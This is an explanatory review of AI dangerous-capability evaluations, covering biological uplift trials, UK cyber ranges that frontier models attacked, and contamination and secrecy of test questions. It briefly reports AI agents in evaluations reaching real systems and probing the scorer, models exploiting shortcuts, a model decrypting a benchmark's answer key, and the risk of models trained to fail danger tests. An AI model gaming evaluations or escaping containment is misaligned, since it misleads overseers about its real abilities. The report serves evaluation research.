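In a planning trial, participants write a plan for a biological attack and graders score it. The baseline is the score of people who have only the internet. A plan covers more of the threat model than a set of separate questions, but the participants never carry it out, so the result depends on the graders' judgment of what would work. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the grading. Anthropic, for example, did not publish the rubric for its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.

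*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early trials. In the first, from 2023, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make the most dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but the trial had no comparison group using only the internet.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, included that comparison in a trial with 45 participants and found no significant advantage for the groups with AI. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no significant improvement. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to show whether it was statistically significant.

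These trials tested models that are now several generations old. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates scored significantly higher with the model (0.64) than those using only the internet (0.37). Even the best plan was not fully workable. The trial tested experts, so it doesn't show whether beginners would improve as much.

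### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The few studies of AI help with hands-on biology published before 2026 were brief or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, which the research group Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests switched off.

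Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know who had used AI, and Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began.

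| Result | With AI and the internet | With the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on the easiest core task, though its lead just missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it only among those who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

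After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates make better use of the data than a count of nine successes, but they deserve less weight than the outcome Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance.

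### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. So few people in the internet group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

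Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to METR, the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But the forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's range of uncertainty. The trial contradicts the forecasts more clearly on how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

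The records of what participants did help explain why the models' high scores on question sets did not carry over to participants' work. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for routine work, but often gave wrong answers on a design task that required choosing the right materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

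Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. However, people who used AI more did no better on the easiest core task than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But it may understate what an attacker could do, because eight weeks is a short time, a determined attacker might work harder, and other people might build better tools on top of the models. The trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

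The trial also does not show what newer models would do. METR counted four major model releases during the trial. A later model that made fewer design errors could remove one of the obstacles participants met without making the manual work any easier. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes the Active Site trial as the only uplift study of sufficient size so far and says that the group plans more. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

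Even a clear effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is only a judgment, but it reflects how much else would have to go right for an attacker.

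### The sceptics' case

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Several of them worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral. They objected to how much the tests left out and to how researchers carried out the studies.

They argue that information is only an early step toward an attack, and that an attacker still needs specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. That number could still be worrying if AI could help even a few of those people over a remaining obstacle. But it suggests that a model's knowledge alone would not turn most novices into a threat.

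Sceptics particularly emphasise hands-on skill, which a written test cannot measure. A person can read how to do something delicate and still fail repeatedly. Epoch AI accepts the point but thinks sceptics may overstate it. Expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is about judgment, which a written test can partly measure.

The Active Site trial supports both positions to some extent. Hong and colleagues had expected the easiest core task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. But very few people completed the whole sequence, and the models' errors in the design task were in the information they gave, which better models might get right. The need for hands-on skill is therefore a real obstacle, but probably not the only one that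 kept people from finishing.

The objection about equipment is harder to test. Virology experts said that laboratories are expensive to build and run, and hard to acquire without being noticed. Planning trials barely address this, and the Active Site trial excluded it by design. Epoch AI notes the counterargument that many people already have access to such laboratories. Li and colleagues add that automation and outsourcing may make equipment less of an obstacle in future. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that an untrained person could get access today.

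Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the studies has held up only in part. They were right that the early trials were small, reported too little and depended heavily on one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which took part in both the RAND and OpenAI trials. But a small trial that finds no significant effect is weak evidence of either safety or danger, and their conclusion that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack rested largely on such trials, and on models from before 2025.

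They recommended studying the whole chain and paying more attention to AI tools trained specifically on biological data. The question sets and trials described here are almost entirely about general language models, so they provide little evidence about the risks from specialised tools.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio accepts many of these criticisms but argues that written and computer-based tests are still useful. It compares them to the test-tube studies that come between a theory about a drug and a clinical trial. It ranks theoretical arguments as the weakest evidence, followed by tests of what a model can do, and then uplift studies in real laboratories. Actual attacks or near misses would be the strongest, although even then it might be hard to prove that AI had made the difference.

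The main argument for the second level is practical. Developers can run a question set on every new model and compare the results, whereas a laboratory trial is out of date within months. SecureBio estimates that developing a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to be reliable costs millions.

METR's figures suggest a smaller gap in cost. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. If a question set becomes too easy for models within months, its makers must also pay for a replacement. METR says the main shortage is of skilled staff, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. It proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using question sets for models released in between. This would work only if developers could tighten safeguards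 after a bad result, which they cannot do for a model that anyone can download and keep.

SecureBio also argues that tests can help rule out danger, but few established question sets can still do this, because the leading models no longer perform badly on them. SecureBio replies that test makers can produce harder sets and that even a saturated set can be informative. Harder questions alone would not be enough, because a model that failed LABBench2's patent questions could still be good at troubleshooting virus work.

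Making the questions more specific to the harm would address that problem but make the test harder to publish. SecureBio thinks that sharing the test privately with auditors and describing the methods in detail would make up for only a little of the lost outside scrutiny.

SecureBio's most useful suggestion is to compare written tests with laboratory trials. Researchers could search a trial's records for points where a model misled someone or helped them overcome a difficulty, then check whether a written test shows the same weakness or strength. They could also check whether models that score higher on the test give people more help in the laboratory. If test scores reliably predicted that help, a cheap written test could replace a trial each time a new model came out.

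Nobody has yet established such a link, and one large trial is not enough to establish it. The trial also let participants switch between models, which makes it difficult to match a person's success to any one model's score.

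## Tests of cyberattack capability

Researchers can't let a model help someone make a real pathogen, so biological tests rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. Hacking is easier to test because evaluators can simulate the target computer network, creating what they call a cyber range. The model attacks the range from start to finish, so the test includes the harmful act itself. However, a range can differ from a real network in important ways, especially in its defences.

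### From puzzles to whole networks

Capture-the-flag puzzles usually test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The best models now do well on them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, according to the AI Security Institute's report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete a puzzle at that level.

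A real attack may take dozens of steps across many computers, and most steps depend on earlier ones. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no chance to retry, would finish the whole attack only about 3% of the time. In practice models can retry, so their success depends largely on whether they notice their mistakes and recover from them. Tests made up of separate puzzles hardly measure this ability.

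Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only individual tasks leads evaluators to underestimate the risk. These failures seem to show that such testing overestimates it, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on individual tasks suggest.

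*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public puzzles and then began to build its own ranges, based on its risk modelling. The puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and they poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker would have to avoid.

### Building and scoring a range

A range consists of virtual machines running various operating systems, connected in a realistic layout, and may include defensive software. AISI planted a route to the target in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, the model must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine.

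AISI divided this route into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, which evaluators use to track a model's progress. The model uses Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools, through a fairly simple harness. During long attempts, the harness condenses earlier work so that the model can continue.

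Counting completed steps shows differences between models that all fail to finish. But the steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of them isn't necessarily halfway to a successful attack. The count also doesn't show what a model could do after the step where it gets stuck. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so AISI couldn't tell from the failure whether the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

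### Results on the first two ranges

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. By May, AISI had tested a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for that version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 steps out of 32 |
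| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three versus six successes would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it had improved. AISI concludes that abilities can jump even when no new model is released, so a test of one checkpoint may soon be out of date.

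### How much the budget matters

The budget for an attempt is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model may process. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even those scores don't show the most the models could do.

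AISI found a similar pattern on its narrower cyber tasks, where each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If ranges follow the same pattern, repeating the gain between 10 million and 100 million tokens would take a budget of about a billion. AISI also found that about 8% of the narrow tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have concluded that the models couldn't do them.

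A low token limit can still be useful for comparing models. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten needs an average of 3.3 attempts per success. If each attempt cost $100, a successful attack would cost about $333, which many criminals could afford. That calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert the victim and make the next one harder, which evaluators can't test on a range without defenders.

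### What the early ranges left out

The Last Ones had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often use. Models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, so a reckless attack could score as well as a stealthy one. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations need active defenders as well as vulnerable machines.

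The first two ranges also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. This suits a threat model in which a criminal has bought a stolen login, but other attackers would have to get into the network themselves. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications or remote services, sending deceptive messages, or misusing valid accounts. A range that starts inside the network provides little evidence of how well a model could do any of these.

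### A harder range

AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. In results AISI published in December 2026, two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated software that protects the machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the target (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

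Without hints, the models had to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation. The fastest run cost about $50.

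Unlike a puzzle score, this result is relevant to a specific threshold, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something close to that. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

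However, the test was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. No security staff watched for the attack or responded to it. The network also lacked the cloud identity services, real users and accumulated old systems that, according to Help Net Security, make most real networks very different. Old systems and careless users are often weak points, so a real network could be easier to attack in some ways.

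AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes what the models can do on this network, but their success rate against real companies could be lower because defenders might stop them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

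AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Separate results would show whether a model struggles to get in or to reach the target afterwards, but not whether it could avoid detection by a security team.

### Containing the model and protecting the scorer

A model that can attack a simulated network may also be able to attack a real one. In 2026, agents under cyber evaluation reached real systems in several incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one challenge in which this happened in 10 of 122 runs. METR judged that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

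Realistic tests need containment. The AI Security Institute now monitors its evaluations in real time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately to keep them within the test.

Evaluators also need to keep the scorer out of the model's reach. Supplying an administrator's password hash seems to be strong evidence of a successful attack, because guessing it is practically impossible. But a model that found the evaluators' own copy could pass without attacking the network. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model succeeded. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from METR's tests of GPT-5.4 on software tasks, where human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts. Excluding those successes reduced METR's estimate of the length of task the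 model could complete from about 13 hours to about six.

### What evaluators publish and what they withhold

AISI publishes the goal, number of steps, token budget and results for its ranges, and for Zero Energy it also describes the defences and the configuration error. Readers can use these details to see what kind of attack a score represents and to question how well it applies to a real company. To repeat the test, an outsider would need a working copy of the network, including its machines, accounts and settings, and AISI's reports don't supply one.

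The reasons for secrecy differ from those in biology, where a good question or answer can itself be hazardous. Many hacking techniques are already public. The NCSC said that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities unavailable to ordinary criminals. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost. A criminal would probably learn very little from a copy of a range with well-known weaknesses.

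A leak would still damage the range as a test, because a model trained on the network might memorize the route. Evaluators would then have to build another range, which can take months. Even a range that stays secret can become too easy as models improve. AISI had kept Zero Energy for its own tests, but two models solved it so consistently that success rates on it can no longer distinguish between them. It may remain useful for testing weaker models, including those that anyone can download.

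Keeping one network private doesn't stop developers from practising on similar ones. SpecterOps, which helped design and build AISI's ranges, also sells ready-made and custom ranges for testing AI, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A model trained on these ranges might do better on AISI's networks because it had learned the designers' habits. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an evaluator who relies on a private range should consider how different it is from those on sale.

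Some cyber results are hazardous for the same reason as biological ones. In tests on real software, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* leaves out the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in widely used systems. Unlike most hazardous biological knowledge, knowledge of a software flaw can become much less dangerous once the software's makers release a fix and users install it, and Irregular could then publish more with less risk.

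Zero Energy may create a similar problem even though its company is fictional. AISI did not build in an attack route, and the models devised new techniques to find one. If those techniques also work on real systems, a full record of a successful run could help an attacker. As models get better at original research, publishing their answers may become more dangerous than publishing the test.

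## Why test questions are kept private

Paskov and colleagues found that researchers may withhold uplift studies for proprietary or security reasons. Evaluators also have other reasons to keep test questions private. A question may be an information hazard, which is true information that someone could misuse. Publishing it may contaminate the training data of future models or let a developer train its model specifically to do well on the test. The questions may also be valuable property.

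Each reason justifies hiding the questions from different people. A vetted biologist can safely read a hazardous question, and a competitor may pose no security risk. An evaluator who doesn't separate the reasons can easily hide more than necessary. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from a group of government AI institutes, recommends being as transparent as possible by default and deciding deliberately what to withhold.

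### Hazardous information

Some tests need detailed questions and answers about how to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out that an open benchmark on bioterrorism would amount to a list of frequently asked questions for attackers. Even without the answers, the questions could be an attention hazard, because they could cause harm by drawing attention to a topic whose details may already be public.

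Research findings can also be attention hazards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their study of novices working at a computer could be one, because readers would learn from it that AI models could raise people with little training to the level of experts. Keeping the test questions private would not have removed this hazard. The researchers published the study anyway, arguing that concealing it would deprive biosecurity specialists of an early warning.

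Researchers sometimes must keep test questions private for legal reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those who run or publish studies of whether AI can help with weapons may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Governments also classify much of the relevant data.

The evidence that test questions would help an attacker is mostly expert judgment. Li and colleagues relied on such judgment when they removed sensitive questions from WMDP. Nobody appears to have measured how useful those questions would be, and an experiment to measure it would be hazardous.

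The main reason to doubt that test questions need to be private is that much of the information in them is already public. *SciHazard* (2026) started from official lists of controlled chemicals and pathogens, databases of software flaws, and accounts of past attacks. It released all 2,400 of its harmful questions so that others could reproduce and audit the work. An attacker gains little from a fact that is easy to find elsewhere. However, experts also checked three technical bottlenecks for each hazard in the set, and a good list of bottlenecks could save an attacker a lot of research. The public availability of the facts therefore justifies releasing individual questions better than it justifies releasing the whole selection.

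If publishing test questions would be hazardous, the least secretive way to deal with the hazard is to share them only with vetted readers. The AAIMES Network suggests sharing them with people who have a legitimate need, and telling everyone else how the evaluators built and validated the set. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal harmful biomedical information, takes a similar approach. Its makers plan to publish the marking rubric and descriptions of 24 scenarios, with placeholders for sensitive details, and to restrict access to the rest.

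### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers enter a model's training data, or when the model can access them during the test. The model can then reproduce or look up an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Tests of harmless skills are as vulnerable to this as tests of hazardous ones. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its questions private for this reason and publishes only examples that it doesn't use for scoring.

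To measure contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8k, a well-known public test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The models most likely to generate GSM8k's problems tended to show a larger drop, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. But the leading models of the time showed little sign of this, and even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

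More recent measurements have found much heavier contamination in some models. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) on 20 public benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test along with their official solutions, in one case copying a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

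When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised. But it also misses questions that a model saw in training but didn't write out in full.

The evidence on leading commercial models is less direct. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much better at guessing missing parts of existing test questions than of newly generated ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination in 13.8% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the accuracy of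 six mostly older models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Some of that drop may be because the indirect wording was harder to understand.

Anthropic reported that its contamination filters for Claude Opus 4.5 removed documents that closely matched test questions but left rephrased problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in the training data. On one problem, the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. The model instead gave the total as 237, the correct answer to the problem.

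Models with internet access can also find answers during a test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the US testing centre's records and found that models succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The effect can be larger on other tests. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. Encrypting the answers may not be enough to prevent this. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research test called BrowseComp and decrypted its answer key.

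Even so, a leak may make little difference to a score. After Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in one of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results, it blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores don't necessarily change the ranking of models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to leak, because specialists' hardest questions circulate less widely. If so, questions about the difficult steps of a threat model may be less likely to leak than most.

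Contamination usually raises scores, so on a dangerous-capability test it is more likely to cause a false alarm than false reassurance. A false alarm could still lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, and would make it harder to tell whether a new model was more dangerous than the last one.

Evaluators can deal with contamination by writing fresh questions or keeping some private, and they can publish the private ones once they no longer need them. Zhang, Da and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three separately developed open models reached 95%. *Uncheatable Eval* warns that recent publication doesn't guarantee a clean test, so fresh questions still need checking. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes that developers publish how much of each public test overlaps with their training data. The tests could then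 stay public, but outsiders would have to trust the figures unless developers also released the data.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced one in 2022, and other test makers followed. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong forum post, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. This suggests their training data included documents containing it, though these could have been articles about the test.

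The post criticises Google for not using canary strings as a filter. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google searches for the test questions themselves, which also catches copies without the string. This helps because people often quote questions without copying the canary. But text matching can miss rephrased questions, as it did with AIME, so it makes sense to use both methods. Anthropic says it used both for Opus 4.5, so it is unclear why the model can still reproduce the string.

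Canary strings only help developers who want to avoid contamination. They don't stop a developer from deliberately training on a test, or an attacker from reading it.

### How a holdout set exposes a leak

A holdout set consists of test questions that the evaluator does not share with outsiders. If a model does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult holdout questions, it was probably trained on some of the published ones.

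Evaluators have to check that the two sets are equally difficult. Zhang, Da and colleagues showed people four GSM8k problems and one new problem, and asked them to find the new one. The participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models that could not have seen GSM8k in training also did about equally well on both sets.

The sets must also be large enough to give precise scores. The AAIMES Network calculates that a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A comparison between two sets is even less certain, because chance affects both scores.

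Suppose a test has 200 published questions, and a model would get 50% of them right if none had leaked. But 30 have leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly. It also gets half of the other 170 right, so it scores 115 out of 200, or 57.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points higher than it would have scored without the leak.

The evaluator also has 50 holdout questions, and the model scores 50% on them. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 3.5 points for the published set and 7.1 for the holdout set. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.5² + 7.1²), or about 7.9 points.

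By the usual statistical convention, the evaluator treats a difference as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or about 15 points here. If the evaluator repeated this comparison with new questions of the same kind, chance would push the difference above 15 points only about 15% of the time, so the inflation would usually go unnoticed.

The table shows the effect of using more questions. In every row, 15% of the published questions have leaked.

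| Published questions | Holdout questions | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 7.9 points | 15% |
| 200 | 200 | 5.0 points | 32% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 3.8 points | 50% |
| 800 | 800 | 2.5 points | 86% |

Increasing the holdout set from 50 to 200 questions roughly doubles the chance of detecting the leak. Adding more holdout questions after that helps less, because the score on only 200 published questions is also uncertain. A reliable check needs many published questions and many holdout questions. GSM1k was large enough that the standard error of its score was at most 1.4 points, but specialist tests are often much smaller. LABBench2, for example, has only 125 troubleshooting tasks. Evaluators with small tests may learn more by checking individual questions for signs of memorisation, as Qin and colleagues did.

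Holdout questions can also leak, because a developer could record them when evaluators test a commercial model through the developer's servers. If both the published and the holdout questions leaked, scores on both would rise, and comparing them might not reveal the leak. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore kept back a few extra problems that were not in GSM1k.

### Training towards a known test

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. A developer that knows a test's topics, format and marking can train a model on thousands of similar questions without using any of the real ones. The model's score may then rise more than its general ability. A holdout set in the same style wouldn't reveal this, because the training would raise scores on both the original test and the holdout set.

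Evaluators can check for the problem by changing the tasks. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Similarly, many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard had earlier done substantially worse on the new problems in GSM1k.

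These drops don't prove that developers trained towards the tests. The modified tasks may have been harder, and models that had memorised the originals would also have done worse. Qin and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different benchmark. When they asked the model to list its instructions for writing a piece in the style of a Bach chorale, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden marking rules.

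Practice on similar tasks can also improve real ability. A model trained on thousands of virology problems may be better at virology, which is what an evaluator of biological risks wants to know.

On a dangerous-capability test, however, a developer may want a low score, because it could then release the model with fewer safeguards. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them while leaving most of the dangerous ability intact. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and used their full emission controls only then. They add that an AI developer usually knows when its model is being tested. The comparison is not evidence that an AI developer has done the same. Still, the risk of falsely low scores is a stronger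 reason for secrecy than the risk of inflated ones, because a falsely low score could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

To prevent this kind of optimisation, evaluators need to hide the questions and the result for each question from developers, but not necessarily from anyone else. They could give developers only a total score, but Bricman points out that even totals can reveal individual answers. If a developer changes one answer, resubmits the test and gets a lower total, the original answer was correct. Evaluators therefore also need to limit how often a developer can take the same test.

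This secrecy makes the results less useful for fixing problems. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped an outside evaluator find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer safe ones, along with a plan to share it with AI developers. That would keep the questions from the public, but not from the companies most able to train models to do well on them.

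### Commercial ownership

Good questions are expensive to write, as METR's estimates for VCT and LAB-Bench show. A company that sells testing may lose customers if anyone can run its tests for free, and a developer may not want to give its competitors tests it paid for.

There is little direct evidence of how often evaluators withhold questions for this reason. Bucknall and colleagues describe developers' commercial secrets in detail, including their training methods and model designs, but attribute evaluators' secrecy to contamination, sensitive content and optimisation. Developers also have their own tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists one called the "Meta BioKnowledge Proxy" alongside WMDP and VCT. If a developer withholds such a test without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the questions are dangerous or because they were expensive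 to produce.

Ownership alone probably doesn't justify keeping questions from a reviewer when the results affect public safety. The owner can give the reviewer access under a contract that prohibits copying, resale or use in a competing test. The owner would keep most of the commercial value, and the reviewer would need security vetting only if the questions were also hazardous.

### Hard cases

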